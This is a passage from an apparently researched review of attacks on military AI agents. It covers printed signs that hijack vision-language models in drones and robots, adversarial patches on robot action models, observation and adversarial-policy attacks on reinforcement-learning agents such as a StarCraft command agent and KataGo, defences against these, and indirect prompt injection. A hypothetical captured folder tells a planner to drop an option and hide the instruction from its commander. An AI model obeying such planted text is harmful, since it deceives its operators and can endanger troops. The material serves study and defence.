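The paper's headline figure for aerial tracking, 95.5%, is slightly higher than its detailed results. Its figure of at least 87% on the real vehicle applies only to GPT-4o. InternVL often made the error the attacker wanted even without a sign, so in the driving task the sign raised the rate of that error by only about 25 percentage points. On new driving images, the increase was 18 points.

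Wording mattered more than colour, but colour also made a substantial difference. In the landing task, a poor phrase in the best colours worked on GPT-4o 6% of the time, a good phrase in plain black and white 26%, and a good phrase in well-chosen colours 73%. In the tracking task, even plain lettering worked 87% of the time.

In one trial with the real vehicle, GPT-4o's written explanation mentioned both the obstacle and the risk of a collision, but cited the sign as a reason to go ahead. Better object detection alone would not have prevented this error.

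Burbano and colleagues also ran the landing task as a complete simulated flight. The drone always chose the clear roof when there was no sign, but flew to the hazardous one in 92% of runs with a sign. This shows that the sign can still work as the drone's view changes during an approach. All the runs used the same two roofs and flight path, so they don't show that it would work in another city.

Unreadable patches did much worse than the signs. In the landing task, a patch covering 5.5% of the image succeeded 10% of the time, and one covering 64% succeeded 40% of the time. The team tested these patches on a different model, LLaVA-1.6, so the comparison with the signs is rough.

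### Newer models and less informed attackers

Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, dropped the assumption that the attacker knows what the user will ask. Their signs address the model by the name its operator gave it. In a small preliminary test, all four models followed a sign with the right name and ignored one with the wrong name. In a navigation task on a real ground vehicle, the attack succeeded at least 80% of the time on each of six models. However, the team counted any answer containing the attacker's chosen word as a success, which could include answers that merely quoted the sign.

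Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, tested ordinary printed notes without searching for the most effective one. They put the notes beside baskets of toy fruit and vegetables, photographed the scene, and asked three models to plan a robot arm's movements. The notes caused the intended error in 27.0% of trials on GPT-4o, 29.4% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% on Qwen3-VL-32B. A friendly note with no instruction never caused it.

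In nearly every successful attack, the model's written explanation mentioned the note, so the success rate is roughly the chance that the model mentions the note times the chance that it then complies. For GPT-4o this is 0.351 × 0.767 ≈ 0.27, and for Qwen 0.242 × 0.207 ≈ 0.05. Qwen mentioned the notes less often, but the larger difference was that it usually refused to follow them.

Notes that claimed to come from an operator or a safety system worked best, succeeding 57% to 80% of the time on GPT-4o and Gemini. Simple location labels never worked. Clearer orders did not protect the models. When the operator spelled out the full sorting rule, the success rate of notes that proposed a different rule rose from zero to 38% on Gemini and 20% on GPT-4o.

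In *Extended to Reality* (Li and Chen, 2026), the attacker chooses the position and angle of a board with text on it so that it looks natural and still misleads the model. A person placed the boards in a real office, home and street. They changed Gemini 2.0 Flash's description of the scene in 52% of images and GPT-4o-mini's in 56%. Averaged over the two models, success was lowest outdoors, at about 47%. The 216 test images included blurred, cropped and rotated copies, so they show fewer than 216 separate scenes.

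Newer models are not consistently safer. In *Devil in the Lens*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) photographed printed prompts through smart glasses and showed the images to twelve models. Qwen3-VL-235B, one of the largest, gave the attacker's answer every time on three tasks, including judging whether the way ahead was safe. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed that safety task 88% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash never did, but Gemini 3 Flash gave false directions more often (54% against 23%). Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 were among the more resistant models. These tests used different signs from CHAI's, so they don't show whether the CHAI search would still succeed on current models.

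### Patches that steer movement directly

Some robots use a vision-language-action model, which takes a camera image and an instruction and outputs movements, such as how far to move an arm and when to close its gripper. These robots have no written plan for a sign to corrupt, but attackers can mislead the model with patterns that contain no words.

*When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) describes a search for one patch that disrupts such a model over many moments, viewpoints and positions. In simplified form, the attacker solves

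maximise E[ d(F(x ⊕ δ, c), a) ], subject to area(δ) ≤ ρ,

where F is the model, x the camera image, δ the patch, c the instruction, a the correct movement, d the distance between two movements and ρ the largest area allowed. The method resembles the one for hiding vehicles from detectors, but the attacker changes a movement instead of a confidence score. Each wrong movement also changes the next camera image, so small errors can accumulate.

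According to *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026), a patch made with a public model can transfer to versions that other developers have trained further for tasks unknown to the attacker. This matters for any army whose contractor starts from a public model. The paper's explanation is that the patch produces features in the model's image encoder like those of the robot's own body, so the model may misjudge where its arm is. The proposed defence compares the visual evidence with proprioception, the robot's own measurement of its joint positions. A patch can't alter those measurements, so this check is more promising than searching for suspicious patterns.

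*Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) puts the pattern on a sphere in the robot's workspace so that cameras on several sides can see it. The attacker needs only the model's outputs to search for a pattern that pushes the robot off its normal path and makes the task fail. All three papers concern robots that handle objects at close range. It would be harder to keep a pattern in view of a drone crossing open country.

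### Signs that an agent needs

The simplest defence against written signs is to cover all text in the image before the model processes it. When Samarakoon and colleagues did this, none of their 5,400 attack trials succeeded, and the robot planner still sorted fruit correctly. But sorting fruit required no reading, while a military vehicle may need to read a minefield warning, a weight limit on a bridge or the marking on a hospital.

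Telling the model to ignore text in the scene has the same drawback and is less reliable. It cut the attack's success rate in the sorting task from 27.0% to 6.7% on GPT-4o and from 29.4% to 0.3% on Gemini. In Li and Chen's tests, a similar instruction only cut the rate from 65% to 43% on GPT-4o-mini. They also tried two geometric checks. Warning the model about objects at implausible angles left the rate at 39% to 42%, and checking that a board moved consistently between video frames left it at about 50%. A real board on a real wall passes both checks because its angle and movement are physically plausible.

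*Devil in the Lens* tests a more selective filter that hides only suspicious text. It finds each piece of text, uses a language model to score how likely it is to be a hostile instruction, and blurs it if the score exceeds 0.7. On the three tasks where attacks on Qwen3-VL-235B had always succeeded, the filter reduced their success rate to between 12% and 15%. Li and colleagues expect it to do little harm to ordinary use because it leaves other text alone, but they acknowledge that it could remove useful information.

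In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, Chang, Xue and colleagues (April 2026) tested seven models with both useful and misleading signs, measuring failures to follow the useful ones as well as obedience to the misleading ones. They use the term "trust boundary confusion" for an agent's inability to tell which signs should influence it, and propose a defence that splits the work into three model calls.

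The first call lists all text and symbols in the image without acting on them. The second compares this list with the user's order and a set of rules for the setting, then classifies the sign as helpful or misleading. The third writes a plan that follows only the user's order if the sign is misleading, or only the sign if it is helpful.

The table shows how often each model followed the two kinds of text before and after the defence. The figures come from tests of image-editing agents, in which the useful text was a copyright notice or a request not to alter the picture.

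| Model | Misleading text followed | Useful text followed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.0% → 0.7% | 65.0% → 99.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0.0% → 0.0% | 3.7% → 97.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.5% → 0.7% | 45.3% → 100.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.5% → 3.3% | 9.3% → 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.5% → 0.7% | 2.0% → 90.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 3.0% → 2.3% | 5.0% → 91.0% |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 0.0% → 0.0% | 3.0% → 38.0% |

The undefended GPT-5 agent resisted every attack, but it ignored nearly all text in the image, useful or not. With the defence, six of the seven models ignored at most 10% of useful text, while DeepSeek ignored 62%. Against more elaborately worded attacks, the GPT-4o agent followed misleading text in up to 5.3% of cases and ignored up to 19% of useful text. A filter that removed all embedded instructions stopped every attack but also removed every useful notice.

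Even a small loss could matter on a long route, since a vehicle that heeds 97% of 200 genuine warnings ignores six. Three calls also take longer than one. If each takes two seconds, a drone flying at 15 metres per second covers 90 metres before it has a plan, instead of 30.

There is much less evidence from physical settings. Chang and colleagues repeated the CHAI landing attack in a single case. The undefended Qwen agent chose the crowded roof, while the defended one rejected the sign because people were visible there. In a test with a real robot arm, the defended agent followed a handwritten warning about wet paint and ignored irrelevant words in a picture.

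The landing sign was easy to refute because the people were in the camera's view, but no camera can confirm that a field contains buried mines. Armies have long put up real minefield warning signs around fields that have no mines. Under a cautious rule, an agent could stop because of a sign but never go somewhere new because of one. The enemy could still halt a convoy with a false warning, but could not use a sign to choose the convoy's route.

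The second call adds another vulnerability because it reads the text that the first call copied from the sign. Chang and colleagues found that, for this reason, text falsely stating that the task is already complete remained a threat. This is then the same problem as hostile text in a document.

### Signs on a battlefield

Distance is the clearest obstacle for the attacker. On the ground vehicle that Ling and colleagues used, the attack's success rate on GPT-4o fell from 93% at 1 metre to 82% at 3 metres and 36% at 5 metres. In the smart-glasses tests, the success rate on Qwen3-VL-235B fell from 67% at 1 metre to 29% at 2.5 metres. Larger letters would extend the range. The simulated camera that Shrestha and colleagues used has a resolution of 5.6 cm per pixel from a height of 40 metres. If a model needs letters ten pixels high, they would have to be 56 cm tall to be readable from that height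 and 1.4 metres tall from 100 metres. Text that size would fit on a large roof but not on most vehicles. A zoom lens would help the attacker by making smaller letters readable.

Attacks also succeed less often when the camera sees the sign from the side or the text is rotated. In the ground-vehicle tests, success was between 3% and 31% when the camera viewed the sign from 60 degrees to the side. In a simulated city, turning the text by 45 degrees within the image cut success on GPT-4o from 92% to 43%. A drone overhead can arrive from any direction, so words on a roof will often appear tilted or upside down. A ground robot driving towards a sign is an easier target because the text grows larger in its view and the attacker gets many attempts.

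Burbano and colleagues added artificial rain to their images, which lowered the attack's success rate in aerial tracking from 91% to 80% on GPT-4o but raised it on InternVL. Motion blur on rough ground had a larger effect in tests by Ling and colleagues, cutting the success rate on GPT-4o from 93% to 30%. None of these experiments used smoke. Smoke thick enough to hide the letters would defeat the sign, but it would also hide much of what the agent needs to see. At night, a drone with only a thermal camera might not see ordinary print, since ink and paper are usually at nearly the same temperature.

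Translating a sign out of English weakens the attack on some models more than on others. Ling and colleagues found that using Chinese, French or Spanish instead of English lowered the attack's success rate from 95% to about 88% on GPT-4o, and from 98% to between 19% and 24% on GPT-4 Turbo. An enemy can write in whichever language works best, but an agent that ignores unfamiliar languages to defend against this would also miss genuine local warnings.

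Giving an agent a narrow task limits the harm that a sign can do, but it does not necessarily make the sign less likely to work. An agent that can only answer whether a car matches a description can't obey a sign telling it to land. The CHAI tracking task was that narrow, yet the attack succeeded more often there than in the other two simulated tasks. For such an agent, a separate detector that cannot read would be a useful check on the vehicle's type, but it could not check a unit name or number painted on the side.

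## Attacks on planners trained by reinforcement learning

Written signs work only on agents that can read, and many military agents can't. The five scout drones, for example, choose where to fly using a policy that turns numbers into movements. An enemy can mislead such a policy by falsifying its observations or by behaving in a way that the policy never learned to handle.

### How a policy learns

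In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error, usually in a simulator. At each step t, it receives an observation oₜ, chooses an action aₜ and gets a reward rₜ, a number that its designers use to mark success or failure. The policy π gives the probability of each action for a given observation. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ],

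where γ is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37% of its full value.

A scout drone might earn one point for every second it keeps an enemy vehicle in view and lose 100 points for a crash. It learns from this score without being told which turns were right. Its skill comes from the situations it encountered in training and may not extend to others. For tasks with an opponent, developers often use self-play, in which the agent practises against copies of itself and so faces a stronger opponent as it improves.

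### Changing what the policy observes

An attack on an image classifier pushes the model away from a known correct answer. A policy has no such answer, only rewards that arrive later. *CIVA* (2026), which attacks agents that act on camera images, states the attacker's goal as

minimise r₀ + r₁ + … + r_T, subject to ‖δₜ‖ ≤ ε at every step t,

where the agent acts on oₜ + δₜ instead of oₜ. The attacker can't compute the gradient of this total, because each reward depends on how the world responds to the agent's actions. A common substitute is to take the action a* that the policy prefers for the true observation and make it less likely:

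maximise −ln π(a* | oₜ + δₜ), subject to ‖δₜ‖ ≤ ε.

Suppose a drone near a ridge would turn left with probability 0.9 and right with probability 0.1. A change that swaps the two probabilities raises the loss, which is the negative log probability of turning left, from 0.11 to 2.30, and the drone probably turns right. Its next image then shows a different valley, so it may lose the vehicle it is tracking even if the attacker does nothing more.

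Other moments matter much less. Over open ground, a left turn and a right turn may be equally good, and forcing one instead of the other achieves nothing. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used this to choose when to attack. An episode of 100 steps offers 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets of moments, far too many to test, so they used a simple rule. The attacker acts only when

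c(oₜ) = max π(a | oₜ) − min π(a | oₜ) ≥ β,

with both the maximum and the minimum taken over the available actions. If the drone's probabilities for left, straight and right are 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32, then c is 0.03 and the attacker waits. If they are 0.96, 0.03 and 0.01, then c is 0.95 and the attacker strikes. In the video game Pong, a change had no effect while the ball was far from the paddle, but one made as the ball approached caused a miss. Across five Atari games, the timed attack cost the agents as much reward as an attack on every step, with a quarter as many changes.

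The rule depends on a confident policy being confident for a good reason, which is more likely if the agent is well trained. Lin and colleagues also tried to lure agents to a chosen state. Their program predicted future images, planned actions that would lead to that state, and altered the agent's observations to produce each action in turn. This worked more than 70% of the time. An enemy who wants a drone to fly into an ambush would find this more useful than lowering the agent's score.

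Early attacks do more harm when an agent has memory, because a false observation can remain there after the attacker has stopped and distort how the agent interprets later, genuine ones. *ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a paper partly from China's National University of Defense Technology, tested four agents that learn an internal model of how a scene changes and carry a summary of the past from step to step. On 20 simulated control tasks, the attacks altered every frame, only the first or second half of an episode, or every nth frame. Early and frequent changes did the most harm. The effect of frequency is consistent with the Atari result, because these sparse attacks followed a fixed schedule, while Lin and colleagues picked the critical moments.

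More elaborate attacks have brought modest gains. In *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, He, Yu and colleagues (2026) based each change on the earlier ones, so that the series worked towards one outcome. Their attack beat the previous best attacks of its type by about 3%. In their black-box tests, the attacker trained a substitute policy on the same task and practised on it. An enemy without the drone's software would therefore still need a good simulation of the drone's mission.

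### A command agent on StarCraft maps

The most direct military test comes from Purdue University and the US Army Research Laboratory. In *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control*, Dabholkar, Hare and colleagues (2023) attacked an agent that directs a whole force in a modified version of the strategy game StarCraft II. In the first scenario, TigerClaw, which Army specialists designed for officer training, an armoured Blue force has to cross a dry riverbed that has only two crossing points and defeat the Red defenders. In the second, Blue defends Fort Irwin in California.

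The agent observes a 256-by-256-pixel map image and 287 numbers, such as the health and position of units. It commands Blue's tanks, infantry, scouts, mortars and aircraft as separate groups. Each group either does nothing or attacks towards one of nine areas of the map. Blue gains ten points for every Red unit it destroys and loses ten for every Blue unit destroyed. In TigerClaw, it also gains ten points for each unit that crosses the riverbed.

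The team trained agents with two standard methods, A3C and PPO. A3C runs many copies of the agent in parallel and pools what they learn. PPO limits how far each update can change the policy, which makes training more stable. The PPO agents trained on about 134,000 simulated battles and the A3C agents on about 376,000.

The attacker knew the full policy and could alter both the image and the numerical inputs before they reached the agent, computing each change with a single gradient step. In most of the tests, the median reward over 100 battles fell steeply even at ε = 0.05, the smallest change reported. The team judged ε = 0.1 the best compromise between doing damage and staying hidden from a person checking the map.

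At that level, the PPO agent in TigerClaw repeatedly sent its units to areas with no Red troops. Some moved back and forth around one spot. Blue's aircraft, which were critical to winning, finished with an average of 2% of their health, while Red's finished with 77%. At Fort Irwin, the agent normally went out to meet the attackers, but under attack it retreated to the bottom of the map. Blue's losses rose only slightly there because the two sides hardly fought, but far more of the Red force survived. In both scenarios, Blue ended far fewer battles in better health than Red, which the team counts as partial wins.

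Altering the map image alone did almost as much damage as altering both inputs, whereas small changes to the 287 numbers had little effect. This fits the earlier arithmetic on image attacks, since tiny changes across the image's 65,536 pixels can add up.

The attack barely affected the A3C agent in TigerClaw, but this agent also played much worse than the PPO agent when neither was under attack. A PPO agent that the team stopped training early behaved the same way. Both gave nearly the same orders whatever small changes the attacker made. An agent that hardly reacts to the map is hard to mislead about it, so a defence has to preserve the agent's skill as well as reduce the effect of an attack.

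The study's main weakness is that its attacker can rewrite the command system's data at every step. An intruder with that much access could delete the Red force from the data, so subtle changes are worthwhile only if they go unnoticed for longer. Dabholkar and colleagues also did not test random noise of the same size as the attacker's changes, so it is unclear how much of the damage required an intelligent attacker.

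Later work has added more evidence for the general finding than for the military one. Zhang and colleagues did include random noise as a control, and they tested attacks on an agent's memory and its estimates of future reward as well as on its actions. They found that these attacks could be as damaging as a direct attack on the policy. But they used robot arms and simulated walkers, and there has been little further work on agents that command forces.

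### Opponents that win by lying down

An enemy can decide what its own vehicles do in front of a drone, but usually can't edit the drone's observations pixel by pixel. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, showed how much harm an opponent's actions can do. They took humanoid robots that other researchers had trained by self-play for simulated contests, froze their policies, and trained new opponents solely to beat them. An opponent received a positive reward for a win and a negative one for a loss or draw. It could play against the frozen policy without limit but had no access to that policy's weights.

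In one game, a runner tries to get past a blocker. The ordinary blocker won 47% of the time, while the adversarial one won 86% of the time without ever standing up. It fell to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over too, even though it could easily have gone past.

To find out why, Gleave and colleagues replaced the blocker's position in the runner's observations with a fixed, normal starting position. The runner then beat the adversary 99% of the time, so the adversary had been winning through what the runner observed, not by getting in its way. However, the ordinary blocker's win rate rose to 78% against the runner that couldn't see its position. Blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of games against the normal runner, so strange behavior alone was not enough to win.

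Results varied more in other games. In sumo wrestling, an opponent loses as soon as it falls, so the adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of its attempts to tackle the adversary. Against two other victims, the adversary won 62% and 45% of the time, less often than the best ordinary opponents. Attacks were also weaker on four-legged robots, whose opponents had fewer joints to arrange. An opponent that can vary the victim's observations in many ways seems more likely to find a harmful one.

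Retraining the runner against its adversary cut the adversary's win rate to about 10%, but the runner then played badly against the ordinary blocker. Training against both opponents largely fixed this, although the ordinary blocker still won about ten percentage points more often than before. Gleave and colleagues then trained new adversaries against the retrained runners. These won at least as often as the original adversary, by lying where the runner would trip over them. Tripping the runner is a more ordinary tactic than confusing it with a pose, which suggests that retraining had removed part of the weakness.

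### Superhuman Go programs

The robots were not especially capable, so a stronger agent might not have had this weakness. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested this possibility on KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. KataGo also learned by self-play. It searches through possible continuations before each move, and it plays better the more positions it examines.

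The first adversary tricked KataGo into ending the game too early. It won 99.9% of games against a version that did not search, and its training took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. A simple rule restricting when KataGo could pass stopped this attack completely. Wang and colleagues then trained another adversary against the protected program, using about 14% of KataGo's training computation.

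This adversary got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured it. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo plays far better than the best humans. KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games when it examined 10 million positions per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer. Human amateurs could beat the adversary. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, sometimes until one move before the capture, so a commander who relied on such an estimate would have had little or no warning.

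People could also use the trick without the adversary's software. One member of the team, an expert player, studied the recorded games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo program over 90% of the time on a public server. Without further training, the adversary won only 6.1% and 3.5% of games against two other superhuman programs, but people later beat both with the same trick. An enemy could use a simulator to find a weakness in an AI planner, then teach drivers or pilots a simple drill to exploit it.

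KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions partway through the ring attack. The old adversary then lost all 50 games against the retrained network, which examined 32 positions per move. After further training, the adversary won 47% of games against the same network when it examined 4,096 positions per move.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) examined later versions of this repair and two others. One of the others alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it. The other replaced KataGo's neural network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts directly. The table shows how often newly trained adversaries beat the repaired programs.

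| Repair | Positions examined per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from attack positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Practice from attack positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds against changing adversaries | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds, against the adversary from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The repairs made attacks harder. The adversary that won 81% of games after nine rounds won only 4% when the program examined 4,096 positions per move. But each repaired program remained vulnerable to some variant of the ring attack, which a person can learn to avoid in minutes. The programs learned to handle the examples they had met without learning the general idea. Since the new network type had the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. In self-play, a program meets only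 opponents that play as it does, so it may never encounter the positions that would correct its mistake.

Go's fixed rules and small number of legal moves help the defender. The attacker, however, can play any number of games against a perfect copy of the victim and loses nothing by playing strangely, whereas a tank crew that behaves strangely in front of a real drone risks being killed. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, and suggest that methods that train a varied population of agents, or that have beaten professionals at poker, may be more robust.

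### Drones and wargames

Few attacks have been published on agents for air combat, drone pursuit or wargames. Such attacks would be a useful test of the small drones in *AgilePE* (2026), which learned to chase and evade each other by self-play and then flew in a real indoor arena, where cameras tracked their movements. The pursuers were competitive with established guidance methods. However, self-play also produced KataGo and the simulated wrestlers, so success against ordinary evaders is weak evidence that a pursuer would succeed against an evader trained to exploit it.

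An attacker can also act through third parties that belong to neither side. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains such agents and tests them in settings that include StarCraft II. A defence that protects policies against altered observations had no effect on the attack, because the victim's observations were accurate. On a battlefield, apparently civilian vehicles might play this role, influencing a drone by where they drive.

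Most of the recent drone research concerns false sensor data. *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (2025) trains a collision-avoidance policy on falsified observations, gradually strengthening the attacks so that the policy learns the basic task before facing the worst of them. Panda and Guo (2025), in *Robust Policy Switching for Antifragile Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction*, argue that policies hardened against one strength of attack perform poorly against attacks of other strengths. Their system keeps several policies and favours whichever has recently worked best. This requires prompt feedback, which a drone drifting towards an ambush may not get until it arrives.

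### Training policies to withstand attack

The most direct defence applies adversarial training, as used for image models, to a whole series of decisions. The developer solves

maximise over π: min over ν: E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ],

where ν is an adversary that chooses the change δₜ at each step, within the limit ε. *SAJA* (2025) describes two versions. In ATLA, the adversary is itself a reinforcement-learning agent whose reward is the negative of the victim's, and the two train in alternation. In PAAD, a "director" network picks the most harmful action, and a gradient search then finds a false observation that makes the policy choose it. This splits the adversary's task into deciding what the victim should do wrong and working out how to cause it.

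A civilian example illustrates the possible gain from adversarial training. *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (2026) trained wind-farm controllers against adversaries that falsified their sensor readings. In the worst case, the controller from the most successful method, an "arms race" between controllers and adversaries, produced 8% more power than a farm that did not steer its turbines. Controllers trained in two other ways produced 32% and 39% less. However, all the adversaries came from the same study, and the Go results show how much a new adversary can change the outcome.

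This kind of training requires a lot of computation. In the nine-round Go experiment, training the adversaries took 18 times as much as training the defender. Training can also stall, according to *Keep on Going* (2025), a paper on training walking robots. An adversary whose only goal is to lower the victim's reward may stop improving, and the victim then becomes good at resisting a weak attacker. To address this, the paper gives the adversary a separate reward for making the robot fail in dangerous ways.

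A cheaper approach is to penalise a policy during training for changing its actions too readily. In a typical form, the developer solves

maximise J(π) − κ · E[ max D(π(o), π(o + δ)) ], subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where D measures the difference between two sets of action probabilities and κ sets the strength of the penalty. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) reports that earlier work found consistent gains from such penalties, with little loss of normal performance. The half-trained StarCraft agents illustrate the danger of setting κ too high. A policy can earn a perfect score on the penalty by giving the same order whatever it observes.

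Some methods add a guarantee. One calculates the lowest value each action could have for any true observation within ε of the received one, then picks the action whose lowest value is highest. Suppose a drone estimates that turning left is worth 8 points and holding its course is worth 6. If the received data is false, the true value could be as low as 2 for turning but no lower than 5 for holding course, so the drone holds course. This choice loses 2 points when there is no attack, but keeps the value from falling below 5 when there is one. The guarantee covers only the drone's own estimate of future reward, which may be wrong. For drones that must keep a safe distance from each other, *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) cites a training method with a theoretical limit on how much an attack can reduce performance.

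Randomised smoothing, described earlier for images, can also cover a whole mission. The drone adds the noise to every observation, and testers measure the share p of missions that still succeed. If B is the total size of the attacker's changes over the mission, measured as for images, the success rate under attack is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).

With p = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, the guaranteed rate is 61% for B = 0.5 and 24% for B = 1. An attacker who spreads B = 0.5 evenly over 100 observations can change each by 0.05, but over 10,000 observations only by 0.005. On long missions, the guarantee covers only tiny changes to every observation or larger changes to a few. The added noise also lowers p even without an attack.

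Simple filters that compress, smooth or add noise to the images did little better than in the tests on detectors. Zhang and colleagues found that the filters restored only a limited part of the lost performance once the attacker accounted for them.

None of these guarantees covers an opponent that behaves strangely, because its position and movements are real and can differ from normal by far more than ε. Developers can still look for such opponents before an enemy does. Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary for one simulated robot in about eight hours on four processor cores, whereas the ring attack on KataGo took the equivalent of over 2,200 days on a single graphics processor. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a faster method, MADRID, which searches directly for situations in which a policy fails, without training an opponent. An unsuccessful search gives only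 limited reassurance, since Go players had used KataGo for about three years and apparently none had exploited the ring before Wang and colleagues' adversary did.

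## Hostile text in the information a language-model planner reads

The planner in the five-drone example works from text rather than its own observations. In wartime, some of that text comes from the enemy, as captured papers, intercepted messages or web pages. An enemy who expects software to read this material can write some of it to influence the software.

### A folder from an abandoned command post

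Suppose the drones find the vehicle in a valley with a northern and a southern road. A week earlier, a patrol brought back a folder that the enemy had deliberately left in an abandoned command post. Intelligence staff scanned it, translated it and filed it in a database. When the vehicle's position reaches headquarters, the planner searches the database for reports about the valley and retrieves the folder along with thirty genuine documents.

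One paragraph in the folder is written for any program that reads the file, rather than for soldiers. Its instructions are to recommend a patrol by the northern road, drop the option of watching from the air, and leave the paragraph itself out of the summary. If the planner follows them, the commander receives a clear, well-written list with one option missing, and nothing on the screen shows that the folder influenced it.

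Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection because the attacker puts hostile text in material the model reads instead of typing a request to it. A web page or a database entry can carry the text. Anyone can publish a web page, but the planner may never find it. The planner will almost certainly read an entry in the right database, but to add one the enemy needs an intruder, a compromised partner or a sensor whose reports are entered automatically.

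Text in the folder could also mislead the planner without giving it an order, for example by falsely stating that engineers have mined the southern road. A planner that reasons well and works as designed will then recommend the northern road. False information misleads human staffs too. In 1943 British intelligence let a corpse carrying forged letters wash ashore in Spain, and the letters helped persuade German commanders that the Allies would land in Greece and Sardinia rather than Sicily.

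A filter can look for injected orders because they contain commands that the reader should not be receiving. But a false report about mines reads like a true one, so it can be detected only by checking its source or comparing it with other evidence.

### Weighing a report that may be false

Bayes' rule gives the weight that a planner should put on such a report:

odds after the report = odds before × P(report | mined) / P(report | clear).

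Suppose staff first put the chance of mines at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. A report like this would turn up 80% of the time if the road were mined and 10% of the time, through honest error, if it were clear. The report is therefore 8 times as likely on a mined road, so the odds become 8 to 9 and the chance of mines rises to 47%. But if the enemy often plants such reports, one might turn up 40% of the time on a clear road. The report is then only twice as likely on a mined road, and the chance of mines is 18%. The report's wording is the same in both cases, and the lower figure depends on a judgement about the enemy that the planner cannot get from the document.

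Copies make the problem worse. If two later summaries quote the folder and the planner counts all three documents as independent, it multiplies the odds by 8 three times and reaches a probability of 98%. The same thing happened when one spoofer misled all five drones. The database has to record where each statement came from so that the planner counts copies only once. NATO armies already grade the reliability of a source separately from the credibility of what it reports, but the grades help a planner only if they stay attached to the text.

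### Why models take data for instructions

A language model receives a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments into which software cuts all text. The sequence contains the designers' standing instructions s, the operator's request u and the retrieved documents d. From it the model computes

P(next token | s, u, d)

and repeats this for each token of its answer. Markers show where each part begins, but they are tokens too, and the model only learned from examples how much authority to give the words that follow them. No component stops the words in d from acting on the answer as the words in u do. The documents have to influence the answer somehow, or the model could not summarise them.

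Database programmers once had a similar problem, when attackers typed commands into web forms and databases ran them. They solved it by sending the command separately from the form's contents, so that the database never interprets the contents as a command. Language models have no separate channel for commands, because they process requests and documents with the same mechanism.

In military work, even people cannot always tell from the text alone whether to act on a document or only report what it contains, because the wording can't prove who sent it. The planner should act on an order from higher headquarters. It should only report the contents of a captured enemy order, which may be in the same database and written in the same style.

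*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) sorts the attacks from a large public competition by strategy, and the most successful ones exploited this weakness. Text that imitated the model's own reasoning succeeded most often, in 4.3% of attempts. Text that imitated the formatting between parts of a conversation worked comparatively well on the GPT and Claude models. Both strategies make the attacker's words look like a part of the sequence that the model has learned to trust.

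### What tools and memory add

A planner that only writes text can do harm only through the person who reads it. Once it has tools, it can also redirect a drone, message a unit or change a record. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, considers any agent exposed if it can both read private data and act on a user's behalf. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, let injected text extract data without any action by the user. If a military planner holds the positions of its own side's units, a similar attack could leak them.

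Harmful actions can look like ordinary work. In one of the competition's scenarios, attackers tried to make an email assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and omit it from its summary. A planner could do the same to a warning from a forward unit, using only tools it is permitted to use.

A hostile document can keep misleading a planner after staff delete it if the planner has copied its content into its notes. Suppose that on Monday the planner reads a folder forged by the enemy and notes that patrols should prefer the northern road. On Wednesday staff recognise the forgery and delete the folder. The note remains, and on Friday the planner treats it as its own earlier conclusion because nothing shows that it came from the enemy. To undo the damage, staff need a record of which documents each note drew on. The folder can also include instructions to repeat the advice in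 every handover summary, so that it remains after old notes expire, or to pass it on to other agents.

The competition did not measure delayed harm of this kind, because each agent worked for a single turn.

### The public competition

The security company Gray Swan ran the three-week competition with several developers and the British and American government institutes for AI security and standards. The competition offered $40,000 in prizes and drew 464 participants, who made about 272,000 attempts on 13 leading models. Of these attempts, 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The results appeared in March 2026.

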